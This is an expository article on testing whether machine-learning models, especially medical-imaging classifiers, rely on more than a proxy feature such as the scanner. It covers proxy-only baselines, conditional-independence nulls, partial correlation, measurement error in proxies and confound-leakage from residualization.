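# Testing whether a model relies on more than an obvious proxy feature

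## What it means to rely on more than a proxy

A machine-learning model can score well by detecting a proxy, something that accompanies what its makers want it to detect. For example, it may detect which scanner took an image rather than the disease, or the layout of a text rather than its meaning. People who study medical imaging, the brain and language models often ask whether a model does more than this, and ordinary accuracy figures are not enough to answer the question.

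Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, which shows how much blood and oxygen the tissue holds. The team had calf images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy volunteers, taken on two machines of the same model. They corrected the images for every difference between the machines they knew how to correct. A neural network could still tell the machines apart without error, and did nearly as well on squares of tissue three millimetres wide.

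They then trained networks to diagnose the disease on sets of 96 people, varying how strongly the disease was correlated with the machine used. When the two were unrelated, the network worked about equally well on both machines. In another set, three quarters of the patients' data came from one machine and three quarters of the healthy people's data came from the other. The network trained on that set did well on test data with the same imbalance, and steadily worse as the imbalance shrank or reversed. When all the patients' training data came from one machine and all the healthy people's from the other, the network diagnosed by machine alone.

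The *target*, y, is what the model is supposed to predict, here whether a person has the disease, and ŷ is the model's prediction. The machine is a *proxy*, c, which is a feature that is associated with the target in the data but that nobody claims the model detects. Statisticians also call it a confound. The *intended feature* is the evidence the model supposedly uses, here whatever the disease does to calf tissue. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a proxy and fails when the proxy and the target are no longer associated. *AUC*, which medical papers often write AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Bender and colleagues' networks reached an AUC of 1.0 for the machine and only about 0.77 for the disease. The team suspects that even a weak link between machine and disease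 misled the networks because the machine was easier to predict.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this kind shortcut learning. In its toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three rules pass a test set drawn in the same way as the training set, so that test can't show which one the network uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well at the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly at new ones. It could recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance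 from a metal token that showed up on the scan, and it drew much of its prediction from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The problem persists in newer architectures. Bender and colleagues repeated their experiment with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and got the same pattern.

The phenomenon is also called the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner's body for cues to stop tapping. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) uses the two names interchangeably. Its examples include speaker recognition systems that learn to recognize the microphone and intrusion detectors that flag any rare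 network address.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a model "relies on the scanner" might mean quite different things, and someone who denies it might be denying any of them:

1. A researcher can read the proxy from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input.
2. The model uses the proxy, so that a change in the proxy alone would change some predictions.
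3. The model uses nothing but the proxy.
4. The model uses the intended feature.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In an early demonstration from language processing, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the networks saw only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to tell past from present. On one network trained only on the past tense, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. When the researchers started a network from random ones instead,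 the probe's accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%, still above chance.

Those networks are now outdated, but the distinction still holds. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats the presence of a property in the activations as necessary but not sufficient for its use, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) builds on the same point. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the probe may be too weak. The photoacoustic networks show the same gap between presence and use in a medical setting. When machine and disease were unrelated in training, the early and middle layers still carried a lot of information about the machine, yet the diagnoses showed no notable difference between machines.

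A model can also use a proxy without relying on it exclusively. For each network, Bender and colleagues compared the two machines on the share of patients it caught and the share of healthy people it cleared. Gaps between the machines appeared even when machine and disease were only weakly correlated in training, and they grew with the correlation. They reached their maximum, where a network calls everyone on one machine sick and everyone on the other healthy, only when the correlation was perfect. Networks with smaller gaps use the machine and something else as well.

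### The scanner example

For example, suppose we have 1,000 radiographs, half of which show disease. A portable scanner took 400 of the diseased images and 100 of the healthy ones, perhaps because staff wheel it to people too ill to leave their beds. A fixed scanner took the other 100 diseased and 400 healthy images.

One model uses only the scanner type and labels every portable image diseased. It classifies 400 diseased and 400 healthy images correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Another model uses only the lesion. It flags 80% of diseased images and clears 80% of healthy ones, whatever the scanner, so it also classifies 800 of the 1,000 images correctly. Both models have an AUC of 0.80 over the whole set.

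Among the 500 portable images, the scanner-reader gives the same answer every time, so it cannot rank a diseased image above a healthy one, and its AUC is 0.50. Its AUC is also 0.50 among the fixed-scanner images, for the same reason. The lesion-reader flags 320 of the 400 diseased portable images and 20 of the 100 healthy ones, and its AUC is 0.80 within each scanner group.

A model can also use both the scanner and the lesion. Suppose it gives one point for a portable scanner and one for a visible lesion. Its AUC is 0.90 over the whole set, higher than that of a model that uses only one of them, but 0.80 within each scanner group. The model with the best overall AUC therefore relies partly on the scanner, and a hospital with only one scanner would get an AUC of 0.80 from it, not 0.90.

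### Two null hypotheses

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, frames the question in terms of conditional independence, with two relevant null hypotheses. Two quantities are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't help predict the other.

The *proxy-only* null is the hypothesis that the model relies on the proxy alone. Under this hypothesis, the prediction ŷ is independent of the target y given the proxy c, written ŷ ⊥ y | c, or equivalently P(ŷ, y | c) = P(ŷ | c) · P(y | c). In the example, the model's answer would carry no information about disease among images from the same scanner.

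The *proxy-free* null is that the prediction is independent of the proxy given the target (ŷ ⊥ c | y). The model would then flag the same share of ill people on either scanner, and likewise for healthy people.

When the target correlates with the scanner, a correlation between predictions and the scanner doesn't show that the model relies on the scanner. The lesion-reader flags 340 of the 500 portable images and 160 of the 500 fixed ones, although it doesn't use the scanner. It flags more portable images because more of them show disease. Comparing images with the same true status removes this effect.

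Evidence that a model relies on more than the proxy comes from rejecting the proxy-only null, the hypothesis that the model uses nothing else. Rejecting the proxy-free null, the hypothesis that the model does not use the proxy at all, is evidence of bias, and this null can also be rejected for a model that uses only the scanner. Spisak offers permutation tests for both nulls and considers the proxy-free null more useful in practice. That seems right for his purpose, which is to find out whether a brain-imaging measure is contaminated by things like age or head motion. But anyone answering the objection that a model "only reads the scanner" needs to test the proxy-only null.

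Both nulls can be false for the same model. The model that adds up scanner and lesion separates sick from healthy people within each scanner group, and it also scores portable images higher than fixed ones among people of the same status. Both nulls can also be true if a model guesses at random, so failing to reject the proxy-free null means little until the model has been shown to predict something.

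| What the model uses | AUC, all images | AUC within each scanner | Proxy-only null | Proxy-free null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.80 | 0.50 | true | false |
| Lesion | 0.80 | 0.80 | false | true |
| Scanner and lesion | 0.90 | 0.80 | false | false |
| Chest tube | 0.80 | 0.80 | false | true |

For the last row, suppose that 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones have a chest tube in place, on either scanner, and that a model looks only for the tube. Every figure in its row matches that of the model that reads lesions. This model relies on more than the scanner, and in fact does not use the scanner at all, but it does not use lesions either. It relies on the tube, a second proxy, which no analysis of scanner, disease and prediction could have revealed because the tube is not one of those three variables.

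Real radiographs contain many features that could serve as proxies. The paper that introduces *RoentMod*, a system for making synthetic changes to chest X-rays, lists several known shortcuts: markers on the image that reveal the hospital or ward, the patient's age, sex and body size, and devices such as pacemakers, tubes and lines. A tester who has ruled out the ward still has to rule out the others. Recording the proxy too coarsely causes a similar problem. If "portable" covers four machines, and one of them serves intensive care, a model that recognises the individual machine will beat chance within the portable group without using the lesion.

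The proxy-free null also has a weakness, because it can be false even when the model never uses the scanner as a sign of illness. For example, portable images may be blurrier, so a model that looks only at lesions might detect 70% of disease cases on them and 90% on images from the fixed scanner. Its predictions would then depend on the scanner given the disease, which makes the null false. Both hypotheses concern patterns in the outputs, and drawing conclusions about what happens inside the model requires further assumptions or an experiment.

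If the portable scanner had taken all of the diseased images and none of the healthy ones, neither scanner's group would contain both diseased and healthy images, so no comparison within a group would be possible. Bender and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside a test set with 16 people in each of the four combinations of scanner and health. They used it even for the networks whose training data did not include all four.

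### When a proxy is legitimate evidence

The data alone don't determine whether a feature is a proxy. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. The same feature can also be sound evidence for one claim and a confound for another.

Whether a fracture model can legitimately rely on age depends on what the model is claimed to do. Older people break bones more easily, so a model that infers age from a radiograph and raises the risk accordingly is using good evidence if the claim is that it predicts who will suffer a fracture in the coming years. If the claim is that it finds fractures already present in the image, age is a proxy. The model will tend to miss broken hips in young patients and flag older patients who don't have one, so researchers test hip-fracture detectors on patients matched for age and similar variables. A third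 claim might be that the model gives doctors new information about future risk. Age is still legitimate evidence for this claim, but doctors already know it, so the model also has to beat chance among people of the same age, which means rejecting the proxy-only null with age as c.

In a less clear-cut example from cancer pathology, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict genetic changes in bowel tumours from ordinary stained slides (*Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*). It predicted mutations in the gene BRAF with an AUC of 0.78 on patients from cohorts it had not seen. But BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that visibly alters the tissue, and the model detects MSI very well, with an AUC of 0.93.

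Of the 645 test patients, 135 had a BRAF mutation, and 96 of those had MSI; of the 510 without the mutation, 429 had no MSI. A rule that called every MSI tumour BRAF-mutated would therefore have an AUC of about 0.78, the same as the model's. The match is partly luck, since the model has to infer MSI from the slide and sometimes gets it wrong. There are also signs that the model uses more than MSI. Among tumours without MSI, the AUCs for the various mutations were between 0.60 and 0.70, and BRAF-mutated cases scored slightly higher than the others. Gustav and colleagues interpret this as partial differentiation, and their pathologists suggest that one feature the model may be detecting is tumour budding, in which small clusters of cells break away at the tumour's edge.

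A laboratory deciding which patients to sequence first can reasonably use the link between BRAF mutations and MSI, which is real biology. But that link is poor support for the claim that the model detects BRAF mutations themselves. The difference matters most for the 39 test patients who had the mutation without MSI and the 81 who had MSI without the mutation, because the model's scores tended to disagree with their sequencing results. It also matters when the model is used on another population. The share of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% across the study's cohorts, so an AUC that depends on MSI in one cohort may not hold in another.

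## Comparing the model with the proxy alone

The rule that classified every tumour with MSI as BRAF-mutated is a *proxy-only baseline*, a model that uses only the proxy and so shows how well the proxy alone predicts the target. To build one, researchers list the features that might serve as proxies, train a model on them, and test it on the same cases as the full model. They can then combine the full model's output with the proxies and measure how much better the combination predicts the target than the proxies alone.

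A model that relies on the proxy alone can't rank cases better than the best possible rule based on the proxy, so a model with a higher AUC than that rule must use something else. But nobody knows the best possible rule, so testers use a baseline model fitted to the proxy in its place, and that baseline may be too weak. If a disease mostly affects the very young and the very old, a baseline in which risk can only rise or only fall with age will do badly, and a network that uses only the age it infers from the image will beat it. Testers therefore try several kinds of baseline model. They also measure the proxy as finely as they can, because coarse or faulty records weaken a baseline too.

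A tie tells us much less. In the scanner example, the lesion-reader and a baseline that knows only the scanner both have an AUC of 0.80, although the lesion-reader ignores the scanner. Adding the model's score to the proxy settles the matter. Once we know which scanner took an image, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it shows disease (a coin toss has one bit). Adding the lesion-reader's answer cuts this to 0.54 bits. Adding the scanner-reader's answer leaves it at 0.72. With H for the remaining uncertainty, the gain is

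I(y; ŷ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ŷ),

and it is zero exactly when the proxy-only null is true. Researchers can estimate it from the fall in log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident wrong forecasts. They have to do so on cases that they did not use to fit the combined model, because an extra input nearly always seems to help on the cases used for fitting. The model that looks for chest tubes would show the same gain as the lesion-reader, since nobody put tubes on the list.

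### Finding candidate proxies

The list usually comes from people who know how the data arose, such as which clinic sent which patients, who took the images and on what machine, or which phrases in a court record reveal the ruling. In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported on a tool that automates part of the search. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from two clinics, one of them specialising in cancer. The clinics' cameras differ in quality, and the cancer clinic's images often include a ruler because doctors use rulers to track tumour growth. A model can learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer.

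Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that scores each recorded attribute of a dataset on two measures. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. *Utility* is how much the attribute c reveals about the target y, H(y) − H(y | c). *Detectability* is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute needs both to be a likely shortcut, because a model can only benefit from an attribute that it can detect and that helps predict the target. *Data AUDIT* (2023) had already used both measures to screen medical images.

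Disease can complicate the second measure. If one clinic has most of the cancers, a network might predict the clinic by detecting cancer. Where the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign cases, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the clinic.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. The most suspicious attributes were year of collection, image height and image width, with utilities of about 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. They had already resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the original size must have left other traces, perhaps of the camera or the clinic. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11, and skin colour had a utility of zero.

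To test how much harm a utility as low as 0.05 could do, the researchers inserted a fully visible artificial mark with the same utility, trained a model on the marked images, and then reversed the link between mark and disease in the test set. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because real traces are harder to see and the reversal was complete.

They also audited medical notes for a model meant to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. Specialty can stand in for both, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

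The audit covers only attributes that someone recorded. The seven that the team scored in the skin images did not include rulers. A valid medical sign will also score high on both measures, so an expert has to decide which of the flagged attributes are proxies. G-AUDIT examines the dataset, so it can't show what a particular model learned.

Other tools search a trained model's activations instead. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detectors in *ShortKit-ML* and tested 12 of them on artificial data, some of which contained no shortcut. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time on the shortcut-free data. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. On real chest X-rays, the same set of detectors flagged both age and race for every model, although the two are distributed quite differently. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the tool's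 yes-or-no thresholds, which can hide real differences.

### One sentence, or no image

In language processing, two 2018 papers made such baselines well known. Both studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, two large datasets on which guessing would be right about a third of the time. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and on several of them did better than always choosing the most common answer. Crowd workers had written many of the second sentences, and they often used words such as "nobody" or "never" when asked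 for a contradiction.

These baselines show that a model could do well on the datasets without comparing the sentences, but not that a model given both sentences ignores the first. Gururangan and colleagues also set aside the items that their one-sentence classifier got right. The leading models of the time did much worse on the rest, which suggests they relied partly on the same cues, though the remaining items may also have been harder for other reasons.

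The equivalent test for questions about images is to withhold the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a series of stress tests of large models on medical benchmarks, found that leading systems often still answered correctly without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reported an extreme case in which a model with no access to images ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark.

A high score without images counts against a benchmark, but it is ambiguous evidence about a model. The question may mention the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too, or the wrong options may be implausible. A model that can guess the answer from the text may still use the image when it has one. The score without images is therefore a baseline. If a model scores 70% with images and 60% without, only the 10-point difference is evidence that it uses them. This baseline may be too low if the model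 never learned to work without images, so a model trained on the text alone provides a fairer one.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used proxy-only baselines unusually thoroughly. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even when they were trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's. The team then tried to predict race from the patients' recorded characteristics alone.

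| What the model was given | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, MIMIC-CXR dataset | 0.54–0.61 |
| Diagnoses, CheXpert dataset | 0.52–0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Three different kinds of model using the combined characteristics scored 0.65, 0.64 and 0.64, while the image networks scored above 0.95 on X-rays from the same hospital. A weak baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The networks must have used something beyond those characteristics as the hospitals recorded them.

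It's harder to say what the network relies on. Race is a social category, as the study stresses, so an X-ray contains no equivalent of the fracture line. Any network that predicts race from an X-ray must do it through some physical or technical trace. According to the study's abstract, the detection is not due to proxies or to imaging-related covariates. The baselines support the more careful wording in the discussion, that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

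The team also tested the image networks within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, and the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC was 0.91 for identifying Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients, close to the figures for all patients. A network that relied only on body mass or disease would have done far worse in these groups.

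One result fits less well. A network the team trained on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of only 0.75. The figure appears in a table, and the details are in the supplement. Balancing a dataset often means discarding much of it, which can weaken a network regardless of which features it relies on. The drop therefore doesn't show that the signal came from disease, but it is a reason not to rule that out.

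Further experiments degraded the images. Filtering out fine detail hurt performance only once the images were badly blurred. Filtering out the broad shapes and leaving the fine texture had little effect, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and it remained better than chance at 4 × 4. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density still left an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR and about 0.95 in CheXpert.

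The researchers also cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one square made little difference to performance, and in most cases networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. They did better on the parts outside the lungs than on the lungs, and best on the full image. Covering the regions that attribution maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

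These tests make some simple explanations very unlikely, such as a hospital's tag in the corner or a peculiarity of one organ. They don't show whether the signal comes from anatomy or from imaging technique. Exposure, contrast and image processing affect every part of an image, so a signal from any of them could also remain when most of the image is removed.

### How the X-ray was taken

None of the characteristics in the combined baseline described how staff had taken the image. Gichoya and colleagues had reasons to think this didn't matter. The networks worked across hospitals, and also when all the images came from a single machine or site. The team added that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, staff had imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, presumably regardless of race.

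The last point is doubtful for MIMIC-CXR. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), 60.5% of the dataset's frontal images are portable ones taken from front to back, as is usual for patients who can't stand. If the need for a portable X-ray varies by race, the view is a proxy for race. Restricting the data to one machine wouldn't necessarily remove this proxy, since settings and positions can vary on the same machine. Success at another hospital wouldn't rule it out either if the same imbalance exists there.

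*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that acquisition settings carry part of the signal that models use to recognise race, and that correcting for these settings made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the x-ray view is a major contributor to race recognition.

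How researchers measure a proxy also matters. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues tested the average pixel brightness of different tissues and got an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, instead used the count of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts discard all the structure in the picture, but they were enough to identify race. The 2022 test had therefore ruled out only average brightness. Researchers still don't know where the grey-scale signal comes from, because bodies and machine settings both affect it.

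Successfully training a network to recognise race also doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and then trained a probe for race on its activations. They left out side views from the start because of Lotter's findings. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.91 to 0.99, which came from networks trained to recognise race.

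Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the race figure on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed the diagnostic AUC, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything but the lungs reduced the race figure further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.70. On MIMIC-CXR, which the network was trained on, neither step much changed how well race could be read.

Sutariya and Petersen also describe earlier work by Glocker and colleagues, who used a different baseline, a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as this baseline did, which suggests that diagnostic training had hardly taught them to use race, if at all.

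### When a score predicts the proxy better than the target

Proxy-only baselines measure how well the proxy predicts the target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) instead proposes testing whether a model's score predicts a permissible outcome, such as law-school grades, better than an impermissible one, such as race. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For instance, a depression questionnaire should track depression more closely than anxiety.

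The analyst converts the score into a probability for each outcome, fitting a separate curve for each on held-out cases. For each person in the test set, the analyst calculates the loss on both outcomes, meaning how far the probability was from the truth, and subtracts the loss on the permissible outcome from the loss on the impermissible one. The model passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and relative sizes of these differences, shows that they tend to be above zero. If there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and compares the ranks with those from random shuffling. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

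Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law-school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but clearly failed for race, which was recorded only as white or non-white. Race was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of people. The other three outcomes, all permissible, were two kinds of grades and passing the bar exam. A version that Coston had trained to hide race also failed.

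In these data, the test makes race look easier to predict than above-median grades even if the score carries no information, because about 93% of the people were white. Ignoring the score and giving everyone a 93% chance of being white yields an average log loss of about 0.25, while giving everyone an even chance of above-median grades yields 0.69. Coston fits separate curves to keep such differences in base rate from distorting the comparison, but the fitting lets the forecasts benefit from those differences. Comparing each loss with that of a constant forecast for the same outcome would be fairer. The worry about race doesn't depend on the log loss comparison, because the model's AUC, which base rates don't affect, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 to 0.76 for the permissible outcomes.

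Base rates probably matter more in Coston's other example, COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS failed the test on age by about as wide a margin as possible, with a p-value of about 1, although its AUC was slightly higher for re-arrest within two years (0.70) than for being under 25 (0.69). Even in the highest-scoring tenth, only a third of defendants were under 25, so being under 25 was uncommon and a constant forecast of it would have done well. COMPAS narrowly failed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a corrected threshold of 0.025.

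Even without the base-rate problem, failing the test would not mean that a model uses only the proxy. In the scanner example, half of the images are diseased and half come from each scanner, so base rates favor neither outcome. The model that adds up scanner and lesion predicts disease with an AUC of 0.90 and the scanner with an AUC of 0.95. With enough data, it would fail the test even though it separates diseased from healthy images within each scanner group.

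## Adjusting statistically for the proxy

Instead of comparing a model with its proxy, researchers can subtract the proxy from the data and see whether what remains still predicts the target. The usual technique is *residualization*, or confound regression, which subtracts from a variable the part that a regression predicts from the proxy. For a model's input features, it works as follows:

1. Divide the cases into several groups, or folds, and set one fold aside for testing.
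2. On the remaining (training) folds, fit a regression that predicts each feature x from the proxy c. This gives an intercept a and a slope b for that feature.
3. Replace each feature with its residual, x′ = x − (a + b·c).
4. Train the model to predict the target y from the residuals.
5. Make the same subtraction in the test fold, using each test case's own recorded proxy but keeping a and b from the training folds. Then score the model.
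6. Repeat until every fold has been the test fold once.

If the proxy is the scanner, the regression simply estimates each scanner's average. Suppose a spot on a radiograph has an average brightness of 120 on the portable scanner and 100 on the fixed one. Subtracting these averages turns both a portable-scanner value of 130 and a fixed-scanner value of 110 into +10.

Fitting the regression on all cases at once would let the test cases influence the training data. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) compares this joint fit with a fit on the training cases alone. In simulated brain data with a genuine link to the target, the joint fit removed the link, while the fit on the training cases preserved it. On real brain scans, however, the joint fit barely changed the predictions, even where other checks suggested that they depended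 on the proxy.

Like a linear baseline, a linear regression misses curved relationships, so it may not adjust a feature that is high in both young and old people. More flexible regressions can fit such curves, but they can also fit chance patterns and so remove signal unrelated to the proxy.

Links that hold in only part of a feature's range are also easy to miss. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) discusses them in lending, where the concern is that a feature reveals a customer's demographic group. For example, a yes-or-no variable might be "yes" for a few members of a group and for nobody else. Its overall correlation with the group would be low, but a model could still use it to identify those people. Sharma therefore measures how much a feature reveals in the part of its range where it reveals the most, and trains a second model to correct features that reveal too much. In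 tests on synthetic and public data, the corrected features revealed less about the group, and keeping them allowed better predictions than deleting them.

### Features, target or predictions

Researchers can residualize the input features, the target or the model's predictions, and the choice determines which question they answer.

Adjusting the features shows whether the inputs can still predict the target without the part that the proxy explains. This method involves training a new model on the adjusted data, so a hospital learns little from it about whether its existing fracture detector relies only on the scanner.

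Adjusting the target means training a model to predict the part of the target that the proxy doesn't explain. If the target is a memory score and the proxy is age, the model has to predict how much better or worse someone remembers than is usual for their age. This shows whether the inputs contain information about the target that age doesn't. It again requires a new model, and it is awkward for yes-or-no targets such as a diagnosis, because the adjusted target is no longer a yes or a no.

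The analyst can adjust the predictions without changing the model, by regressing ŷ on c, subtracting the fitted values and checking whether the remainder is still associated with y. For a model that already exists, this is the most direct test of the proxy-only null. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this adjustment to models that predict which texts people will reward, such as stories that readers upvote. They regress each model's score on a set of suspect variables and keep the remainder.

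If the analyst adjusts both the predictions and the target, the correlation between the two remainders is the *partial correlation*:

r(ŷ,y | c) = [r(ŷ,y) − r(ŷ,c) · r(c,y)] / √[(1 − r(ŷ,c)²) · (1 − r(c,y)²)]

Suppose a model predicts the severity of heart disease from chest X-rays, and we suspect that it only detects how much fat the patient carries. The hospital has recorded everyone's body-mass index. The model's predictions correlate with severity at 0.5 and with body-mass index at 0.7, and body-mass index correlates with severity at 0.6. If the predictions were related to severity only through body-mass index, their correlation with severity would be about 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.08 higher, and the partial correlation, controlling for body-mass index, is 0.08 / √(0.51 × 0.64), or about 0.14. This would be barely significant at the usual 5% level with 200 patients,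 and easily significant with 1,000. The model seems to detect something besides fat.

### Errors in the record of the proxy

Body-mass index is an imperfect measure of body fat. Suppose its *reliability* is 0.84, meaning that 84% of the variance in the recorded values reflects real differences in body fat and the rest is random error. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, here about 0.917. The predictions' correlation with actual body fat is therefore 0.7 / 0.917, or 0.76, and severity's is 0.6 / 0.917, or 0.65. The product of the unrounded figures is 0.42 / 0.84 = 0.5, which equals the correlation between predictions and severity, so the true partial correlation is zero. The model's predictions contain no information about heart disease beyond body fat, and the apparent extra signal came entirely from error in measuring the proxy.

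Westfall and Yarkoni drew psychologists' attention to this problem in 2016. Larger samples make it worse, because they shrink the p-value but not the spurious correlation of 0.14. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026), which proposes a test that spans perception and judgement, gives a similar calculation. If half the variance in both the targets and the control measures is random error, adjustment leaves a correlation of 1/6 between targets that share nothing except what the controls were supposed to remove.

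The problem may be especially serious for models that work from images. An X-ray shows the fat itself, so a network may measure it more accurately than the hospital's records do. The more accurately a model detects the proxy, the more information it will seem to use beyond the recorded version.

*A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) lists several methods for correcting it that assume the classical model, in which the recorded value is the true value plus random error. One requires at least two separate measurements of the confounder. Others require the variance or distribution of the error, or a good estimate of it. An analyst who has neither can still calculate how reliable the proxy would have to be for the finding to hold. For simple correlations like those above, the break-even reliability is r(ŷ,c) · r(c,y) / r(ŷ,y), which is 0.84 in the example. If the true reliability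 could plausibly be that low, the partial correlation of 0.14 is no evidence that the model uses anything else.

### When adjustment adds the proxy

Residualization can also put information about the proxy into features that had hardly any. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) call this *confound-leakage*, in a paper of that name. They demonstrated it with an extreme case, using the target itself as the proxy. No proxy can be more closely related to the target, so subtracting it from the features should make prediction harder.

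They trained a small decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of threshold questions, to predict which of a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. Its AUC on test data was 0.75. After they adjusted the features by regression on the target, the AUC rose to 0.98, even though the adjusted features were nearly identical to the originals (median correlation 0.99). They then shuffled each feature among the customers, which removed any information it held about them. Without adjustment, the tree's AUC on the shuffled features was 0.48, no better than guessing. With adjustment it was 0.99, so the adjustment must have supplied the information.

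This can happen because subtracting a group's average can leave values that reveal the group. Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and is 1 in 52% of portable images and 50% of fixed-scanner images. Before adjustment, it reveals almost nothing about the scanner. Afterwards, its value is either 0.48 or −0.52 on portable images and either 0.50 or −0.50 on fixed ones, so the exact value identifies the scanner. A linear model can't use this, because the two scanners' averages are now equal, but a decision tree can put a threshold between −0.52 and −0.50. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' demonstrations, with two yes-or-no features from a heart-disease dataset, adjustment shrank the tree from 117 nodes to five and raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.99. Rounded features, such as age in whole years, carry the same risk.

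Leakage can also arise from the shape of a feature's distribution. If one group's values have one peak and the other group's have two, subtracting each group's average moves the single peak between the other two. A decision tree can then separate the groups with two thresholds.

When the proxy is ordinary, the leak reveals the proxy rather than the answer, but this is enough to mislead. In the scanner example, the scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.80. A decision tree trained on leaky residuals could therefore reach 0.80 by identifying the scanner, and its makers would report that figure as the accuracy "after adjusting for the scanner".

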